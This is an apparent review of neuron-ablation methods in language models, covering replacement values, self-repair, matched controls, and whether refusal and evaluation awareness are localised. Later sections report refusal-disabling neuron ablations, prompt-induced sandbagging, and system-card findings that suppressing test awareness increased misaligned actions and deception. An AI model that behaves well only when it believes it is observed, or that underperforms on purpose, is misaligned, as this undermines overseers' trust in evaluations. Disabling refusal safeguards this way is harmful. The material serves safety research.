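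The result of an ablation can depend more on what replaces the units' activations than on the loss of the units. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports tests that replaced the activations of a random half of the units in Mistral 7B's attention heads. The intact model predicted the next word correctly 60.1 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 48.0 percent when the replacements were zeros, 49.7 percent when they were averages, and 51.3 percent when they were each unit's most common value. It fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent when they were activations from random or machine-generated text.

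Pochinkov and colleagues distinguish losing a unit's information from adding noise with an unsuitable replacement. All these methods discard the unit's information about the current text, so the much larger drop with unrelated activations must come mostly from what the replacements added. No constant was best in every case, since when they ablated 90 percent of the units in another language model, RoBERTa, replacing activations with zeros did less damage than using the most common values.

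In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson use optimisation to find the constant that least damages the model's performance. This reduces the harm from a badly chosen replacement, but they acknowledge that even this constant can give later layers misleading information, a problem they call spoofing. For a neuron that distinguishes true from false, every constant may still signal true or false on some statements.

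### Does self-repair begin with the ablation?

Varying the dose can also help show what later components do. A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay at its usual level until the signal is weak enough, then start to contribute. A component that always opposes the core should change gradually with the dose.

Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to several doses. At each dose, they swapped one later component's activation for its value on the partner statement and measured how much the margin fell. They call this fall the component's contribution, so a component that opposes the correct answer has a negative contribution. Between full reversal and the normal signal, they describe it with a straight line:

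contribution = b + γλ

The intercept b is the component's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and γ measures how strongly the component depends on the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which supports the correct answer more as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Gemma shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements in the intact model, its contribution was −1.42, so it worked against the correct answer. When the researchers fully reversed the core's signal, its contribution rose to +0.47. The fitted line gives −0.33 at the midpoint, which suggests a gradual change. A researcher who saw only the first two values might think the neuron had switched on to repair the damage.

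Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, chosen because their output weights strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. The slope differed significantly from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio might be different among components chosen another way. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the contributions at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Beyond full reversal, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

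Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components already oppose the core in the intact model. Ablating the core removes what they were opposing, rather than causing them to start compensating. This is the same mechanism as Rushing and Nanda's cancelling neurons, but Ahmad and colleagues propose it as the general explanation of self-repair. It could also explain why self-repair seemed so noisy, since the same replacement value changes the core by a different amount on every prompt.

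The researchers repeated the test on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, for which others had already identified the important heads. Of the ten later heads that the intervention could affect, seven had linear responses, and all seven were counterweights. Two barely responded. The tenth had a curved response, which became nearly linear when the researchers controlled another head along with the core. The strongest counterweight was a head already known for suppressing words the model is about to predict.

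The evidence for gradual compensation is good in these experiments, but it does not rule out switching. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to averages over several hundred pairs. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, its average response could still look like a smooth slope. Checking individual pairs at many doses would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers say it would contradict their account if a component with almost no influence in the intact model became active only after an ablation.

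Their results also conflict less with the earlier findings on normalisation than they seem to. In the three neurons they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in contribution. But they swapped the core's signal for its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They note that the result does not apply to deletions, where Rushing and Nanda found the larger effect. Counterweights and normalisation can both contribute to the same self-repair.

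### Damage from activations that never occur

Ablation can also make an irrelevant unit look important. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 1 and 4, and the only later unit that uses it computes

max(0, 1 − activation)

Suppose a unit affects the network's answers only through a later unit, which outputs zero on every real input. The first unit then has no influence on those answers. Setting it to zero, however, makes the later unit output 1, and if the next layer gives this output a large weight, the answers may change completely. This damage comes from a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. Replacing the first unit's activation with its average would do no harm.

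Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), show that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways. Even a successful intervention may therefore mislead, because forcing a unit to a high value might produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

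The researchers offer a way to keep activations closer to their natural range, but no general method for telling which departures are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is difficult because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Using a value taken from real inputs reduces the risk for the ablated unit itself but does not eliminate it, because that value may never occur together with the other units' current activations.

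### Neurons whose removal breaks the whole model

Ablating some units causes so much general damage that they would seem necessary for almost any concept. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found such neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They recorded its activations while it described pictures of ten kinds of object, ranked the neurons by activation size, and set them to zero one after another.

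When Lu and colleagues zeroed five MLP neurons, the model stopped producing text. On pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800, while zeroing five randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect. Zeroing the same five neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object, and the collapsed model also failed on prompts without an image. If Lu and colleagues had tested only dogs, the results would have looked like strong evidence that these neurons encode dogs.

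The comparison with random neurons could not show why the five were special, because Lu and colleagues had chosen the five for their large activations. Setting them to zero therefore changed the network far more than zeroing typical neurons would. The model may depend on the information in those neurons, or only on their activations staying near their usual level. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would help to separate these possibilities. If the model kept working, the neurons would resemble unit 3 in the first sport network, whose constant output the next layer depended on.

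The number of neurons needed for a collapse also differed greatly between models. InstructBLIP, another image model with about 7 billion parameters, collapsed only after the researchers zeroed between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. The comparison is not exact, because they used a different ranking for this model that also included how sensitive the output was to each neuron. Neither ranking necessarily finds the smallest set of neurons that causes a collapse.

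Lu and colleagues also scored how well each description matched its picture, which helped to distinguish general collapse from narrower damage. When they zeroed 30 to 150 of the 9,216 units in the part of InstructBLIP that passes image information to the language model, the descriptions matched their pictures about as poorly as chance. Perplexity only doubled or tripled, so the model had lost much of its access to the image but could still produce text.

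### A control that does the same general damage

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison in their study of grammar, *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They examined MLP neurons that often respond very differently to similar inputs, which they identified by how far the neurons' pre-activations (the inputs to their nonlinear function) depart from a bell curve. Unlike ReLU, the smoother functions in most current models let through part of the signal in negative pre-activations. Kong and colleagues removed only that part by setting negative pre-activations to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged.

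They did this to 1 percent of the MLP neurons in every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is roughly 4,600 neurons. They then tested whether the models still gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and compared the results with two controls:

- **The same number of neurons.** They altered equally many randomly chosen neurons in each layer.
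- **The same rise in perplexity.** They altered neurons with the most bell-shaped inputs, adding more until the model had become as bad at predicting ordinary text as it was after the targeted change. This took 20 to 50 percent of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model.

Only the targeted change caused a large drop in grammatical accuracy. The first control shows that altering an arbitrary 1 percent of neurons is not enough to cause such a drop. The second is more informative, because a model that gets worse at predicting text in general might also make more grammatical mistakes. This control shows that general damage of this size doesn't have to affect grammar much.

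The two changes can produce equal perplexity while harming different predictions. Compared with the second control, the targeted change in Llama did more harm to predictions of articles, auxiliary verbs, punctuation and similar items, but not of nouns or main verbs. This fits the claim that the neurons support grammar, but these items are also very common, so the neurons might help to predict common words whether or not grammar is involved. A third control could alter other neurons in a way that harms predictions of common words as much, then test whether grammatical accuracy falls as far.

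### Choosing a matched control

The basic ablation test already matches the layer and the number of units. These studies suggest matching two more properties, which complete the list below.

| Property to match | What could explain the result if it differs |
|---|---|
| Layer | Units at one depth may matter more than units at another |
| Number of units | Removing more units usually does more damage |
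| Size of the change in activation | The target units may simply be more active |
| General damage | The model may have become worse at everything |

The third property needs some care, because an MLP neuron affects the residual stream through its output weights. Replacing its activation a with v changes the block's output by a vector of length

|a − v| × length of the neuron's output weights

A good control neuron has a similar product of activation and output weight size to the target neuron on the same inputs. Matching activations alone is not enough if the target neuron has much larger output weights.

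A large change in the output is hard to match by ablating typical neurons. Suppose the target neuron changes the output by 20, while each control neuron changes it by 0.5 in an unrelated direction. Ablating n control neurons together changes the output by about 0.5√n, so matching the target takes 1,600 of them. The control then no longer matches the number of neurons ablated. A researcher can instead look for single neurons that are unusually active but unrelated to the concept, or use separate controls for number and size, as Kong and colleagues did for number and general damage.

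Using a control that raises perplexity as much as removing the target neuron does can also hide a real effect. If the neuron supports grammar, removing it will raise perplexity partly because the model makes more grammatical mistakes. The control may raise perplexity by damaging many abilities, including grammar, so the target neuron could look unexceptional even though the model depends on it. A clear difference from such a control is good evidence of a specific effect, but finding no difference is weak evidence against one.

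## Are safety-relevant concepts localised in a model?

If developers knew which units signal a harmful request, they could monitor only those units, or strengthen them so that the model refuses more reliably. Both plans assume that the concept is localised, meaning that a small, known set of units carries it. If other units also carry the concept, the monitor will miss requests that activate only those other units, and the rest of the network may offset the strengthening. However, if the concept is localised, damage to a few units could disable a safeguard.

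Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that a single neuron can control refusal in seven language models. In the sport network, however, unit 1 could be necessary even though unit 2 held the same information. The number of units that can break a behaviour is therefore a poor estimate of how many carry the concept.

### Neurons that safety training changes

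*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how many neurons it takes to produce safer behaviour. The researchers trained three language models with about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them further to avoid harmful answers. This training only multiplied each MLP neuron's activation by a learned factor. The neurons' weights stayed the same, so the researchers could compare each neuron before and after training.

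They ranked the neurons by how much their activations on the same text differed between the versions with and without safety training. Then they had the version without safety training write answers, replacing the top-ranked neurons' activations at every step with those from the safety-trained version. This tests whether the neurons are sufficient for safer answers, not whether they are necessary.

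About 20,000 neurons were enough to recover over 90 percent of the safety-trained models' performance, by Chen and colleagues' account. That was 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores for safer ones. Because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, it is more informative to calculate how much of the improvement came back:

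share restored = (score before − score with copied activations) / (score before − score after safety training)

Llama 2 scored −2.4 before safety training, −11.8 after it and −12.0 with copied activations. Copying the activations therefore reproduced 9.6/9.4, or 102 percent, of the change from safety training. The share was 97 percent for Mistral and 81 percent for Gemma. On three other collections of harmful requests, the share ranged from 67 to 104 percent.

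Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect, so not just any large set of neurons would work. But this control changed the network much less, because Chen and colleagues had chosen the neurons that safety training changed most. Since the training could act only by rescaling MLP neurons, copying enough of the most changed ones was bound to restore much of its effect. The result is informative because 3 to 6 percent of the MLP neurons were enough. Ordinary safety training can change all of a model's weights, so some of its effect may lie in the attention heads.

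The neurons were not specific to safety either. They overlapped considerably with the neurons that helpfulness training changed most, although the two kinds of training required different activations. Giving the shared neurons their activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and giving them their activations from safety training made the models less helpful. The words that the top neurons promoted most strongly had no apparent connection with safety. A classifier could still use the neurons' activations to predict whether an answer would be harmful before the model wrote it. The neurons are therefore useful for monitoring as a group, but this doesn't mean that each one detects harm.

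### A search for refusal neurons in ten models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found much smaller sets. They studied ten vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether the same neurons lie behind refusals of harmful text and of harmful images. Their definition of a neuron included components of the attention output as well as parts of the MLP, which gave about a million candidates per model. The search had four steps:

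1. They collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and shortlisted the neurons whose activations differed most between the two groups.
2. They replaced one shortlisted neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests, and measured how much less likely the model became to open its answer with a typical refusal. They averaged this effect over 250 harmful requests.
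3. They did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the shortlist, spread over the layers in the same proportions. A candidate passed if its effect stood out from the controls' after false-discovery correction.
4. They held all the neurons that had passed at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice to find backups hidden by self-repair.

The shortlist by itself is weak evidence. It contained 1,800 to 2,300 neurons whose scores lay more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. On a bell curve, 0.27 percent of values lie that far out, or about 2,700 in a million, so one would expect a list of this length even if no neuron had anything to do with refusal. The two groups of requests also differ in topic, so a neuron that responds to any mention of weapons could make the list. The replacement test in step 2 should remove such neurons.

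That test has the same weakness as the random-neuron comparison in Chen and colleagues' study. The activations of neurons outside the shortlist differ less between harmful and harmless requests, so setting them to their average on harmless requests changes them less. As with the true/false neurons described earlier, the replacement also adds the signal for the opposite case, here a harmless request.

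Li and colleagues ran the search once with harmful text and once with harmful images. They paired every image with the same neutral question, so only the image could be harmful. After each search, they fixed all the neurons they had found at their average activations on harmless inputs and counted refusals again. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points, first on held-out examples from the collections used in the search and then on new collections.

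| Model | Text neurons | Held-out text | New text | Image neurons | Held-out images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | −21.0 | −16.5 | 1 | −40.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | −33.0 | −21.0 | 4 | −23.6 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | −15.5 | −7.5 | 3 | −7.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | −14.5 | −4.5 | 1 | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | −9.0 | −7.5 | 9 | −33.5 | +0.4 |
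| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | −9.0 | −7.5 | 8 | −40.0 | −1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | −21.0 | −15.0 | 5 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | −18.5 | −11.5 | 9 | −8.5 | −6.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | −17.5 | −2.0 | 0 | – | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | −29.5 | −8.0 | 0 | – | – |

The text neurons, 48 to 130 per model, make up about 0.01 percent of the total. Their effect carried over to new text in every model, although Gemma's effect of 2 percentage points is only 4 of 200 requests. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the effect, because perplexity changed by at most 7.4 percent, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models given that test.

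However, Li and colleagues did not replace an equally large set of control neurons at once. The 300 controls show the effect of replacing one ordinary neuron, but not the effect of replacing 88 together, the average size of a text set. Replacing a random set of the same size, matched by layer and by the size of the change, would measure that combined effect.

The sets may also be incomplete. The first round found only 38 to 78 percent of the text neurons, and three rounds may not have been enough to find them all. The rounds added 64, 29 and 30 neurons in Gemma, and 40, 1 and 10 in GLM. Some of the neurons found later may not be backups. The researchers could test only the top 500 candidates in each round, so removing the confirmed neurons made room for others further down the list.

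In a larger test, Li and colleagues used 472 harmful requests, with and without accompanying images, that at least eight of the ten models normally refuse. Holding all the known neurons fixed lowered the average refusal rate from 92 to 49 percent, so about half of the refusals did not depend on these neurons. Their influence was large in some models, with a drop of 87 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-2B but only 8 in Qwen3.5-9B.

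### Losing the phrase or the decision

A model can stop using a standard refusal phrase and still refuse. To check for this, Li and colleagues measured refusals both by searching for common refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o judge whether the model had declined. The table above uses GPT-4o's judgments.

The two measures sometimes gave very different results. On the 200 new text requests, holding Qwen3.5-9B's text neurons fixed lowered the share of responses with a refusal phrase by 30.5 percentage points, but lowered the share that GPT-4o judged to be refusals by only 7.5 points. Most of the change was therefore in how the model worded its responses rather than in whether it refused.

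The ratio of the second drop to the first roughly measures how much the decision itself changed. On the 472 harmful requests without images, it ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM. It also varied between sets of requests. Gemma's ratio was 0.09 on the 200 new requests but 0.97 on the 472, so the same neurons can appear to affect mainly phrasing on one test and the decision on another.

The search method makes this outcome likely. Step 2 measures the probability that an answer opens with a typical refusal, so a neuron that affects only the opening words can pass. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) likewise found about 50 neurons that control the wording of refusals but not the decision to refuse. Ablating them changed the format of 80 percent of the responses to 520 harmful requests but led to only 3 harmful answers.

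A monitor that relies on neurons that track phrasing could miss a refusal in unusual words, and strengthening those neurons might make a model apologise more often without refusing more often. To show that a neuron encodes the decision to refuse, researchers therefore have to judge complete answers, both when selecting neurons and when testing them.

### Refusing harmful images

Held-out data can mislead when it comes from the same source as the data used in the search. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one image neuron lowered refusals of held-out images by 40 points, a larger drop than 105 text neurons produced for text, but it had no effect on new images. One collection supplied 82.5 percent of the harmful images used in the search, and Li and colleagues suggest that the image neurons respond to visual patterns that recur in such collections rather than to harm.

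GLM and Gemma were the two models without any image neurons. GLM refused only 5.7 percent of the harmful images, so there was little refusal behaviour to locate. Gemma refused over 90 percent of them, but still no neuron passed.

The false-discovery correction may have widened the gap between text and images, because its cut-off depends on how many candidates pass. If 76 of 500 pass, their p-values can be as high as 0.0076, which corresponds to an effect about 2.4 standard deviations above the controls' average. If only one neuron passes, it needs a p-value below 0.0001, or an effect of about 3.7 standard deviations. A neuron with an effect of 3 standard deviations could therefore pass in the text search, where many stronger neurons also pass, but fail in the image search. The lack of transfer to new images doesn't depend on this cut-off and is better evidence of a real difference.

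The text neurons also had some effect on images. When Li and colleagues combined new harmful images with the neutral question, holding the text neurons fixed lowered the average refusal rate from 65 to 46 percent. Holding the image neurons fixed raised it by 5 points on average, with changes from −6.9 to +24.0 points across models. About 70 percent of the image refusals still occurred with the text neurons fixed, so a monitor or edit tested only on text could fail on many of them.

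Li and colleagues conclude that the models store visual safety diffusely. Their evidence is an experiment in which they found the directions in a chosen layer that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, removed some of them and counted refusal phrases. They report that five directions capture most of the effect for text, while the effect for images keeps growing up to 50 directions. The table shows the change in refusals, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model in which they also removed random directions.

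| Directions removed | Text, chosen | Text, random | Images, chosen | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

For images, removing one chosen direction had an effect 25 points larger than removing a random one. The gap was 22 points with five directions and 28 with fifty. Most of the apparent growth therefore also occurs with random directions, and relative to them, one chosen direction does nearly as well as fifty. In three other models, the effect for images grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, but without a random comparison it is unclear how much of that growth is specific to harm.

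The result for text is also hard to interpret as localisation. The effect levels off after five directions, but removing those five lowered refusals by only 5 points, so most of what makes this model refuse text must survive the removal. In GLM, removing five directions lowered text refusals by 48 points. The experiment on directions therefore does little to show that text refusal is concentrated and image refusal diffuse, and the evidence for that contrast comes mainly from the neuron results.

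### Directions for evaluation awareness

Safety researchers also look for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when this representation is active, it will behave better in tests than in real use. Researchers could monitor the representation to flag test results affected by it, and could suppress it during a test to see how the model behaves without it.

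An independent researcher studied this representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and posted the results on an online forum in 2026. The researcher computed a direction for it by taking the difference between the model's average activations on prompts framed as a test and on prompts framed as real use. Because tests often look different from ordinary requests, the researcher presented each question in both a benchmark format and a natural format, and used both framings with each format. Within each format, the two framings of a question differed only in a short marker phrase.

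The score was the probability that a test prompt ranks above a real-use prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The direction scored about 0.99 on new questions with the familiar framings, and about 0.81 with new framings in matched formats. The null, based on random directions, prompt length and format features, reached about 0.64. The direction therefore carries some information about testing in general, but much less than the first score suggests.

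Layer 24 had the best score on familiar framings, 0.99, but one of the worst on new ones, 0.635, which was no better than the null. Layers 8, 12 and 14 scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on the new framings. The direction in layer 24 had apparently picked up the particular marker phrases. Comparing its score with 0.5 instead of the null would have made even this layer seem to generalise.

The researcher then tested whether steering with the direction affects sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The researcher used a prompt to induce sandbagging on 300 multiple-choice questions. In layer 12, accuracy was 1.77 points lower with the strongest steering towards evaluation awareness than with the strongest steering against it. This difference was smaller than the 5-point minimum set in advance, and it was not clearly distinguishable from the effects of 24 random directions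 of the same length (p = 0.20).

In layer 24, steering over the same range raised accuracy by 11.3 points. This was the opposite of the expected effect, since more evaluation awareness should have increased sandbagging and lowered accuracy. Steering along random directions changed accuracy by as much. A study without norm-matched random steering might have reported the change as a finding about evaluation awareness.

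These results are weak evidence that evaluation awareness never causes sandbagging. The pushes were so small that they barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The sandbagging also came from a prompt, so it may not have depended on whether the model represented the situation as a test. A model that had learned to underperform only in tests would be a better subject.

The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag, scoring 0.54. Part of the problem was that there were no reliable labels to test it against. One method labelled an answer as sandbagged if the model got the question right under an honest prompt and wrong under the sandbagging prompt. Another did so if small random changes to the weights restored the right answer. The two methods gave the same label for only 82 of 153 questions.

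### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has run similar experiments on its own Claude models and published them in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test with 100 scenarios that give the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files. The model took no misaligned action, but in over 80 percent of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The test therefore left open whether the model would behave as well if it did not represent the situation as a test.

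Anthropic's researchers selected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. The researchers then steered the model in the direction opposite to each vector, one vector at a time, at every position in the text.

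Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made the model remark on tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8 to 9 percent. For most vectors, the rate stayed between 0 and 5 percent. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents of the same length as the selected ones. These reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

Random latents are a stricter control than uniformly drawn directions, because such directions had less effect than latents in GPT-2 small. The random latents produced no misaligned actions in ten sets of 100 scenarios, so it is unlikely that just any push of this size causes misconduct. The comparison is still uneven. The researchers adjusted the steering strengths to produce large effects while keeping the text coherent, and the figure of 8 to 9 percent comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, so it would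 probably be lower on new scenarios. The random latents also matched the selected latents only in length, and the four vectors from contrasting prompts, which varied in length, had no matched control.

The effect depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, inhibition led to misaligned actions in at most a few cases, and in a test about financial crime it led to none. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but notes that even under the most effective inhibition, the model took misaligned actions less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was 11 percent.

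Comparing a vector with random latents can't rule out that it mixes evaluation awareness with something else. If part of the vector represents ethical behaviour, inhibiting it would make the model behave worse whether or not the model recognises tests. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct. Steering with vectors for other features of the same scenarios, such as the presence of an authority, would test this more directly.

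Anthropic also tested whether the vectors matter when nobody intervenes on the model. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version and examined those that did not mention testing. The activations of four selected latents predicted which of these responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The latents therefore explain little of the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour, even though intervening on them can change it.

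The results also suggest that evaluation awareness is not localised in one latent. All 14 vectors affected what the model wrote about tests, but only some affected its actions. Anthropic suspects the representation has many dimensions, some related to talking about a test and others to recognising one. A monitor that reads a single latent could miss the part that influences behaviour.

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview had better-matched controls. Anthropic used three vectors, for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Each was the difference between activations on matching sets of prompts with and without the concept. Anthropic built the random controls in the same way, but from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to safety, such as one in which a train arrives and one in which it leaves. It scaled both kinds of vector to a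 standard length.

Inhibiting the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The random controls had smaller or nonsignificant effects. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The experiment used an early version of the model, so the effect may differ in size in the final version. The control sentences also differ from the real prompts in topic as well as in the concept, since they describe events such as a train's arrival rather than an AI system at work. Control pairs about an AI system in two situations unrelated to testing would be a stricter test.

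Anthropic made similar measurements on later models. The Opus 4.7 system card, as quoted in the commentary *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, states that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more than it did in other recent models. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has only modestly affected its behaviour.

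Evaluation awareness is hard to detect reliably. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared a direction like those above with an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. The two methods' results were only weakly correlated. After the researchers removed scenarios that mention testing, 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated conversations showed evaluation awareness, mostly without any remark about it. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the rate was roughly 0.3 percent. The real sessions are an imperfect baseline for false alarms because, as Anthropic points out, false alarms may be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

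Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also relies on descriptions of activations. In one simulated conversation, the model gave a dependent user good support over many months, while the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned. In other cases, the descriptions pointed to a test and the model took an unauthorised action anyway. The same representation can accompany good and bad conduct. Anthropic drew these cases mostly from transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either combination is. A description of an activation also doesn't establish that the activation influenced the model's behaviour.
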